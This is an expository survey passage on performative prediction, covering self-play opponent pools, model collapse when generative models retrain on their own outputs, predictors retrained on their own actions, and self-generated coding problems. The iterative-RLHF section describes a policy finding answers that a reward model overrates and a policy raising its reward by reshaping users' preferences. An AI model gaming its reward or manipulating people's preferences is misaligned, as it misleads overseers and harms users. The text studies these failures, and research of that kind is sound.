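When a learner draws its opponents uniformly from all its past policies, it still faces older policies more often over a run, because they have been in the pool for longer. If it adds a policy after each of 500 games, it plays the first policy about seven times on average and the 250th less than once. Hernandez and colleagues tried giving recent policies more weight, but the cycling returned.

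Judging each scheme by its whole set of saved versions, with each side picking the best mixture from its set, changed the ranking. Training against the latest copy then did about as well as the other schemes, and slightly better than using the whole history. This training cycles, quickly producing versions that specialize in rock, paper and scissors. No single version is stable, but a player can mix them into almost any strategy, including a stable one.

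These results come from one run per scheme, which the researchers describe as representative. A single run can mislead, as Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, a study of a Chinese team card game. They added a signal to self-play training that measured how much each round had improved a team's predicted chance of winning the match. One selected agent trained with the signal clearly beat its counterpart trained without it, but the signal helped in none of five repeats with new random seeds. They connect such variation to performative prediction because each policy generates the matches that train the next, although their setting differs from the formal models.

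Much larger experiments suggest that good regularization can replace the pool. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured exploitability, the average gain of a worst-case opponent, in five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. These games have millions of decision situations but are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly.

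Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings. The algorithm behind DeepNash and methods based on fictitious play, response oracles and regret minimization did not outperform three ordinary policy-gradient methods with suitable entropy bonuses. The researchers suggest that policy gradients looked weak in earlier comparisons partly because the bonuses that work in these games are larger than those usually used for a single agent.

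Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Generals.io, a full strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent always trained against its current copy, with an entropy bonus and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server.

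An earlier agent for the same game used human replays, extra rewards and a pool of opponents, and reached only the top 25. The two agents differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of opponent pools, but the later agent does show that superhuman play in a complex game is possible without one.

### Where self-play departs from the theory

When self-play draws opponents from a pool of past policies, the environment depends on every earlier policy. The guarantee in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* then applies only to the sequence of policies as a whole. If the learner's average regret is at most g, no fixed policy would have scored more than g higher on average against the opponents the learner actually met.

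This guarantee can be weak evidence of a learner's strength. A learner averages zero against a copy of itself, but its average against a pool of old versions can be high. Suppose it wins 80% of its games against the pool and loses the rest, for an average score of 0.6. The guarantee then allows a rival to score up to 0.6 + g against the average opponent in the pool. This limits how badly the pool can lose, but it does not directly measure how the latest policy would do against a new opponent.

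A copy always changes exactly as much as the learner, so even without a pool, the learner's influence on its environment is not weak. But the copy's movements are predictable, because both players use the same algorithm and move gradually. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) uses this predictability in a method that predicts the next round's payoffs from the last round's. If all players use the method, each one's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play, so in two-player zero-sum games the error of the average strategies after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. Hedge's general guarantee falls only in proportion to 1/√T. For a game the size of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, the fixed limit is about 421, so the new guarantee improves on Hedge's only after about 320,000 rounds. The method also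 assumes that players see the exact average payoff of every action.

Neural networks weaken the guarantees further, because payoffs are not concave in a network's weights and a small change in the weights can change the policy greatly. Straka and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common method that limits the benefit of large changes in the action probabilities in each update. This makes training steadier but does not guarantee that it converges.

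Averaging is also harder with networks, because playing the average of a thousand past policies requires storing them all or training another network to imitate their average. Straka and colleagues instead kept a running average of the weights, and found that the averaged network consistently played better than the latest one. They think averaging smooths out abrupt changes between updates. Averaging strategies helps in a similar way in rock-paper-scissors, but the theorem about average strategies doesn't cover averages of weights.

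### Memory in sequential games

In a game with several moves, the opponent helps determine the next position, so a change in the opponent changes the transition probabilities. Mandal found that in this situation even mixtures can fail to be globally stable, because an opponent's visits to each state vary from round to round.

Games in tree form avoid the problem if the players have perfect recall. In a tree, each position has only one history, and a player with perfect recall remembers everything it has seen and done. The probability that a rival reaches a given decision point is then the product of two factors:

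- the probabilities of the rival's own earlier actions;
- the probabilities of the opponent's moves and of chance events, such as dice rolls.

The rival's own factor is the same in every round, whatever the opponent does. The other factor changes, but it doesn't depend on the rival, so the learner can use it to weight the payoffs at that decision point. The rival's total gain is then a sum with one term for each decision point. Each term is a fixed number times a gain no larger than the learner's regret bound at that point. If regret is low at every decision point, no rival gains much overall. Counterfactual regret minimization works this way, and Rudolph and colleagues say most researchers regard it as the gold standard for games small enough to store in a table.

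Memory also solves Mandal's survival chain. Both actions lead to the same next stage, so a policy that sees only the stage can't base its choice on its earlier actions. With ten stages and a 20% chance of failure from each unsafe action, such a policy survives at most 34.9% of the time. A policy with memory can choose its first action by coin toss and repeat it at every stage. It survives 55.4% of the time whichever action is safe, which equals the average for the two rivals that each always play one action. The learner can make the global gap arbitrarily small by mixing two slight variations of this policy, one facing each version of the chain.

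The same example shows why fictitious play has to draw one past policy at the start of each game and keep it to the end. Drawing either "always action 1" or "always action 2" this way leads to survival 55.4% of the time on average over the two versions. Averaging their action probabilities at each stage would give a policy that chooses either action with equal probability every time and survives only 34.9% of the time.

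Perfect recall greatly increases the number of decision points, though. The ten-stage chain has ten for a policy without memory and 1,023 for one that remembers its actions. Agents for large games therefore use summaries of the past. DeepNash receives the last 40 moves and what the history has revealed about each piece, and the Generals.io agent receives the opponent's army and land totals for the last 512 turns. The argument for perfect recall applies to these agents only approximately.

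### Skill gained on the way

Many developers use self-play because the agent improves during training, whether or not it reaches a stable point. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and how AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. The average score in training stays at zero throughout, so it does not reflect this improvement.

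Exploitability does not track playing strength well. A perfect player might beat both a beginner and a world champion in every game, which would make the two equally exploitable. In Stratego, Perolat and colleagues could not estimate exploitability during training, because finding the best response to a policy takes too much computation. The results against people show that DeepNash and the Generals.io agent are strong, but not how close either is to a stable policy.

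The speed of improvement also depends on factors that stability doesn't capture, such as whether an untrained agent ever wins. In the full version of Generals.io, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and a random policy almost never captures the opponent's base. Training on full-size maps from the start was ineffective, even though the agent always played an evenly matched copy of itself. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart each time the agent could win 60% of its games against random play. These easier stages don't change the full game's stable policies, but the agent needed them to start learning.

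## Models trained on their own outputs

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data such as text or images and can then produce new examples from it. If developers train the next version on those examples, the model shapes its own training data, as a self-play agent does, but without an opponent.

### Refitting a model to its own samples

Suppose the training set contains nothing but the last version's output. Let p_θ(z) be the probability that model θ produces the example z, so that the distribution map is simply D(θ) = p_θ. Training minimizes the log loss, ℓ(z; θ) = −log p_θ(z), which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. On data from φ, the risk of θ has two parts:

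Risk(θ, D(φ)) = H(p_φ) + KL(p_φ ‖ p_θ).

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the data are, and even a model with exactly the right probabilities incurs this loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The best response to φ's data is therefore φ itself, so every model is performatively stable, including one that produces gibberish.

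The performative risk is the entropy H(p_θ), so the performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest entropy. A model that always outputs the same sentence has zero loss. Neither performative stability nor performative optimality is a sensible goal here, because neither definition involves real data.

The first term in the gradient of the performative risk is zero for every model, so ordinary supervised updates on fresh samples leave the model unchanged on average. The steering term is the gradient of the entropy. A method that reinforced outputs according to their own log-probability would follow this term to lower the entropy, making the model more repetitive every round.

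### Drift from sampling noise

For a bell curve with mean θ and a width fixed at 1, the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, and ε, β and m all equal 1. The feedback ratio ρ is therefore 1, so refitting pulls the mean neither towards any particular value nor away from it. With finite samples, each refit adds sampling error that nothing corrects, so the errors accumulate.

If a model generates a certain phrase with probability 1/1,000, a training set of 1,000 phrases generated by that model has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the phrase is missing, a new model fitted exactly to that set gives it probability zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeatedly training models this way ends, with probability 1, in a model that produces a single output.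 The chance that a given output is the one that remains equals its original probability.

A bell curve narrows in a similar way if its width is also fitted. Maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log loss, estimates the variance by the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The points lie closer to that mean than to the true one, so with n samples the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/n on average:

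E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n)σ²ₜ.

With n = 100, the average variance falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 rounds. In a typical run it falls to about 13%, but a few runs with a large variance raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the variance averaged over many runs stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still tends to zero with probability 1. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in one run, since a developer of large language models usually has only one line of models.

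The basic theory of retraining works with whole distributions, so it doesn't account for this drift. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) extends performative prediction to finite samples, though for supervised models. In its worst case, the model's predictions come true in the training sample but prove false in the wider population, so a model can look accurate on its own data and do badly elsewhere. A generative model that trains only on its own samples has the same problem.

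### The first collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare outputs, from late collapse, in which its distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. They attribute collapse to sampling noise, model families that cannot represent the true distribution, and training procedures that do not find the best fit.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, and Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 115 to 34. The model then read every block of 64 tokens, or word pieces, and wrote the next 64, and the next generation trained on these continuations. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later generations still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When they kept a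 random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation, one prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Sampling noise was probably not the only cause. The experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. The data then come from a sharpened version of p_θ, so a model can collapse even with unlimited samples. Suppose generation squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If two continuations start at 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

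Researchers have since used "model collapse" to mean quite different things. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers and found at least eight definitions, with conflicting ones sometimes used in the same paper. Researchers disagree about whether collapse is inevitable largely because they measured different things and handled the old data differently.

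### Mixing in real data

Let λ now be the share of training data that comes from the latest model, and let the rest be fresh real data. P* is the real distribution of the next token in a given context, and Pₜ is the model's. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the log loss reproduces the training mixture, so

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and the real data by λ. If a word follows a given context 30% of the time in the real data but the model gives it a probability of 10%, and λ = 0.9, the model's probability rises to about 28% after 22 rounds. Hardt treats this as another case of retraining towards a stable signal, which here is the real data.

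The share of real data can shrink over time and the gap will still close, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the initial gap remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever.

Real data also limit the drift from sampling noise. For the mean of a bell curve with fixed variance σ², each round multiplies the old error by λ and adds a new one with variance σ²/n. The variance of the error settles at

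σ²/(n(1 − λ²)).

With n = 100 and 90% generated data, the typical error is 0.23σ, compared with 0.1σ for real data alone. When all the data are generated, the error grows without limit.

In this loop ρ = λ, and stability is the right target because the only stable model is the true distribution. The performative optimum is biased towards predictability. Suppose a continuation follows 70% of the time in real text and half the training data are generated. The performative optimum, which accounts for the model's effect on the data, would give that continuation a probability of about 90%. Its performative risk would be 0.54, compared with 0.61 for the stable model.

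In practice, models cannot represent every distribution. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the best available fit to the real data is still a fixed point of retraining on any mixture of real data and the model's own samples. This model has the lowest loss on the real data by definition, and it also has the lowest loss on its own samples, so no other model can have a lower loss on a mixture of the two.

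Whether retraining returns to that model after a small disturbance is a separate question. If there are k generated examples for every real one, Bertrand and colleagues prove that it does when

k(1 + Lδ/α) < ½.

δ is the distance between the best model's distribution and the real one, L limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes with the data, and α is the curvature at the best model. Even for a perfect model (δ = 0), the condition allows less than one generated example for every two real ones. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in Hardt's idealized setting any constant share of real data is enough. Bertrand and colleagues note that their result needs assumptions only near the best model, whereas the original convergence theorem for performative prediction needs a loss that is strongly convex everywhere.

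They tested the result on image generators, using 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals and 70,000 of faces. In each round they added generated images to the full real dataset and continued training. All the models deteriorated when trained only on their own images. One diffusion model stayed stable on the objects and animals even with equal numbers of real and generated images, but on faces it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

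### Keeping the old data

Developers often add new data to what they already have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that collapse, defined as error that grows without bound, does not occur if generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. All their experiments drew the generated data at random, so they did not test the sharpening that beam search introduces.

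The bell curve shows how accumulation works. Suppose the first batch contains n real points, and each later batch adds n points drawn from a bell curve of the same width around the current pool's mean. Batch k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its sampling error moves the mean by only 1/k as much. The variance of the total error is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. With n = 100, the typical error after 100 batches is 0.13σ if the data accumulate and σ if each batch replaces the last. No real data arrived after the first batch, and by then they made up 1% of the pool.

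Accumulation keeps the model near its first fit, but the model needs new real data to get closer to the truth. Hardt shows that old generated data slow this progress. If every round adds r real and g generated examples to the pool, the gap between the model and the truth shrinks roughly like t^(−r/(r + g)) after t rounds. When 10% of each addition is real, halving the gap eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by 1,024. If the developer instead discarded the old pool and trained on 10% real data and 90% output from the latest model, halving the gap would take seven rounds. Accumulation also violates the assumption that the distribution map has no memory, because the pool depends on all earlier models.

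These results still depend on the model family. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about that family, maximum likelihood with accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the sample size grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases that violate these assumptions, where collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution from real data alone.

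*Context Collapse* (2026) reports earlier work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This finding is much more pessimistic than the results above, but it is compatible with them if the synthetic data come from a fixed, flawed source. A model that fits the mixture then retains 0.1% of the source's error, however large the dataset. In Hardt's loop, the source is the latest model, so the source's error shrinks as the model improves.

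*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, but in Hardt's model a constant share of fresh real data restores any lost output. The difference is whether such data are still available and recognizable, and on the web they may not be. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), generated content there is increasingly common and indistinguishable from real data, so it will inevitably influence models trained on scraped data.

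### Outputs that users select

Much generated text and imagery reaches the next training set only because someone liked it enough to post or keep it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform where users choose among several outputs and the next model trains on their choices. If users choose among very many candidates, retraining multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(τr), where r is how well the output matches users' preferences and τ is how strongly their choices depend on r. With τ = 5 and a difference in r of only 0.1, the ratio of the better-liked output's probability to the other's grows by 65% each round, which makes it 148 times as large after ten rounds.

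Selection removes most of the stable models, because without real data a model is a fixed point only if users like all its outputs equally. Wei and colleagues also let users' preferences move towards the average features of what the model produces. Because users come to like what they see, any single output can then take over if it starts with a large enough advantage.

The distribution map in this loop is stateful, since the next training set depends on both the model and the users' current preferences. With enough real data, there is again a single equilibrium that does not depend on the starting point. However, the theorem's condition is extremely conservative, since at τ = 5 it requires that fewer than one example in ten billion be generated.

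In practice, far less real data was enough. In experiments with ten image classes, users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove that class from 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. With 90% real data, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares of the output, whichever of the two classes users initially preferred.

These experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preferences still had about 82% of the weight. Changing that rate did not alter the basic pattern. Most settings were run only once.

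Wei and colleagues also use the real data to choose the equilibrium. They wanted each of four expensive classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A real dataset weighted towards those classes met this target with 67% generated data and cost 44,043 units a round. An evenly balanced real dataset cost 41,000 units with 50% generated data, but all four classes fell below 8%. With 20% generated data, the balanced dataset met the target but cost 65,600 units.

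### Predictors that learn from their own actions

A model that predicts what people do can also act by taking the actions it predicts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain why even a perfect predictor can be a poor agent, and why retraining it on its own actions helps.

In one card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. To make it play well, its developers ask it what a winning player would do. Among random players, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

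This prediction is correct for the training data, but it leads the model to make a mistake when it plays. Most random players who start with a diamond later play something else and lose, but the model would not, because it has learned that only diamonds win from there. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence", meaning that the model chooses its first action as though a less competent player would choose the rest.

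Suppose we retrain the model on its own games and ask it again what a winner would do. The training data now come from a player who always follows a diamond with two more.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| First model | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |
| After four | 89% | 94% |

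Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite decision process with a win-or-lose reward at the end, if the initial policy gives every action nonzero probability. Without that condition, the process can get stuck. For example, a policy that always starts with a heart never produces a game that starts with a diamond, so a policy trained on its games will also always start with a heart.

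Hidden information causes a related failure, which earlier work named "auto-suggestive delusion". Suppose a model learns from a stock trader who knows whether a price will rise. The model sees the trades and profits but not the trader's knowledge, so it learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades by itself, it treats its own random choice as evidence of what the price will do. Training it on the results of its own trades would correct this, because half of those trades lose money.

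To test this, the researchers trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The code's first ten settings were always the same, and only the experts knew the last five. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts cut a measure of its delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The main change was that the model's estimate of its chances became more realistic. At noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem describes only the limit.

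Douglas and colleagues contrast this retraining with self-play. The retraining doesn't need a second player, and in their noughts and crosses experiment the opponent played randomly throughout. The environment M(π) is the same for every policy, and the goal is ordinary optimality. The distribution of the model's own successful runs plays the role of D(θ). Each round of retraining changes what kind of player the model implicitly predicts will finish the game, and the performative formalism doesn't represent that prediction separately.

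### Reward models that learn from the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model, the policy, using a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often repeat the process, fitting the reward model to judgments of the policy's latest answers and then training the policy against the new reward model. The policy therefore influences its own future rewards, as in performative reinforcement learning. Here, M(π) contains the reward model that developers would fit to π's answers.

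Suppose a policy chooses the length x of its answers, from 0 to 10, and the true value of an answer is x(10 − x). The reward model is too simple and gives each answer a score of φx. If all the answers have length x, the best fit is φ = 10 − x. As long as φ is positive, longer answers score higher, so a policy that treats φ as fixed lengthens its answers until x = 10. That policy is stable, but its answers have a true value of 0. After φ is refitted, the score equals the true value, so the performatively optimal length is 5. The policy that treats φ as fixed follows only the ordinary part of the gradient, 10 − x, and ignores the steering part, −x. The two parts cancel at x = 5.

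Steering therefore helps here, whereas in the forecasting examples it made forecasts less honest. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that standard training fails because it omits this term. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the resulting narrow data can reinforce the error. A policy that anticipated the next refit would avoid overrated answers, because their scores will fall once people judge them.

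Calculating the exact term takes too much compute for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first penalizes answers in proportion to how far the reward model overrates them, which requires knowing the true preferences. The second estimates that error from how much the reward model's predictions changed at its last update.

The language experiment trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for 500 rounds, with a frozen model standing in for human judges. Another model then compared the final answers to 817 questions. Answers from the model trained with the true-preference penalty won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256, with the rest tied. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because the penalized policy, when choosing its answers, also had information that standard training lacked. The second approximation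 didn't have that advantage, and its lead was much smaller, at 242 wins to 201. In separate tests with small networks, a more flexible reward model often made standard training much better aligned, so the reward model's limits cause part of the problem.

The case for performative optimality also assumes that people's judgments measure something the policy cannot change. If the policy can change what people want, it can increase its reward by making them easier to please. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this influence with decision processes whose reward function can change in response to the system's actions.

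Suppose a recommender can turn a reader of long articles into a fan of short videos, and the reader would reject the change beforehand but approve of it afterwards. Whether a policy that causes this change is optimal depends on which preferences count. The formalism cannot determine this, because its loss function is fixed in advance. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences count and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

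### Problems that a model writes for itself

A language model can also write its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model writes programming problems and solves them, without any problems written by people. Each problem requires it to work out a program's output from a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks that each problem is valid and that the answers are correct.

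As a solver, the model earns a reward for correct answers. As a proposer, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver makes N attempts at a problem and each succeeds with probability s, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)ᴺ.

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate, s, is about 26%. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy and earn the proposer less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

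Here, D(θ) is the distribution of problems and checked answers that the current model generates. As in dataset aggregation, the model influences which problems come up, but not which answers are right.

The developers wanted the model to improve on outside tests, not to reach a stable point or the lowest loss on its own problems. A solver could keep succeeding 26% of the time while both the problems and its skill advanced, much as a self-play agent's average score stays at zero. Although all the training problems involved code, average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points for a general model with seven billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialized in programming. The performative risk does not measure this transfer from code to mathematics.

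Without the interpreter, the same loop could go wrong. Suppose the developers treated the solver's most common answer as correct, and on some problem it gave the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time. Training would then reinforce the wrong answer until the solver always gave it, at which point its measured loss would be zero.
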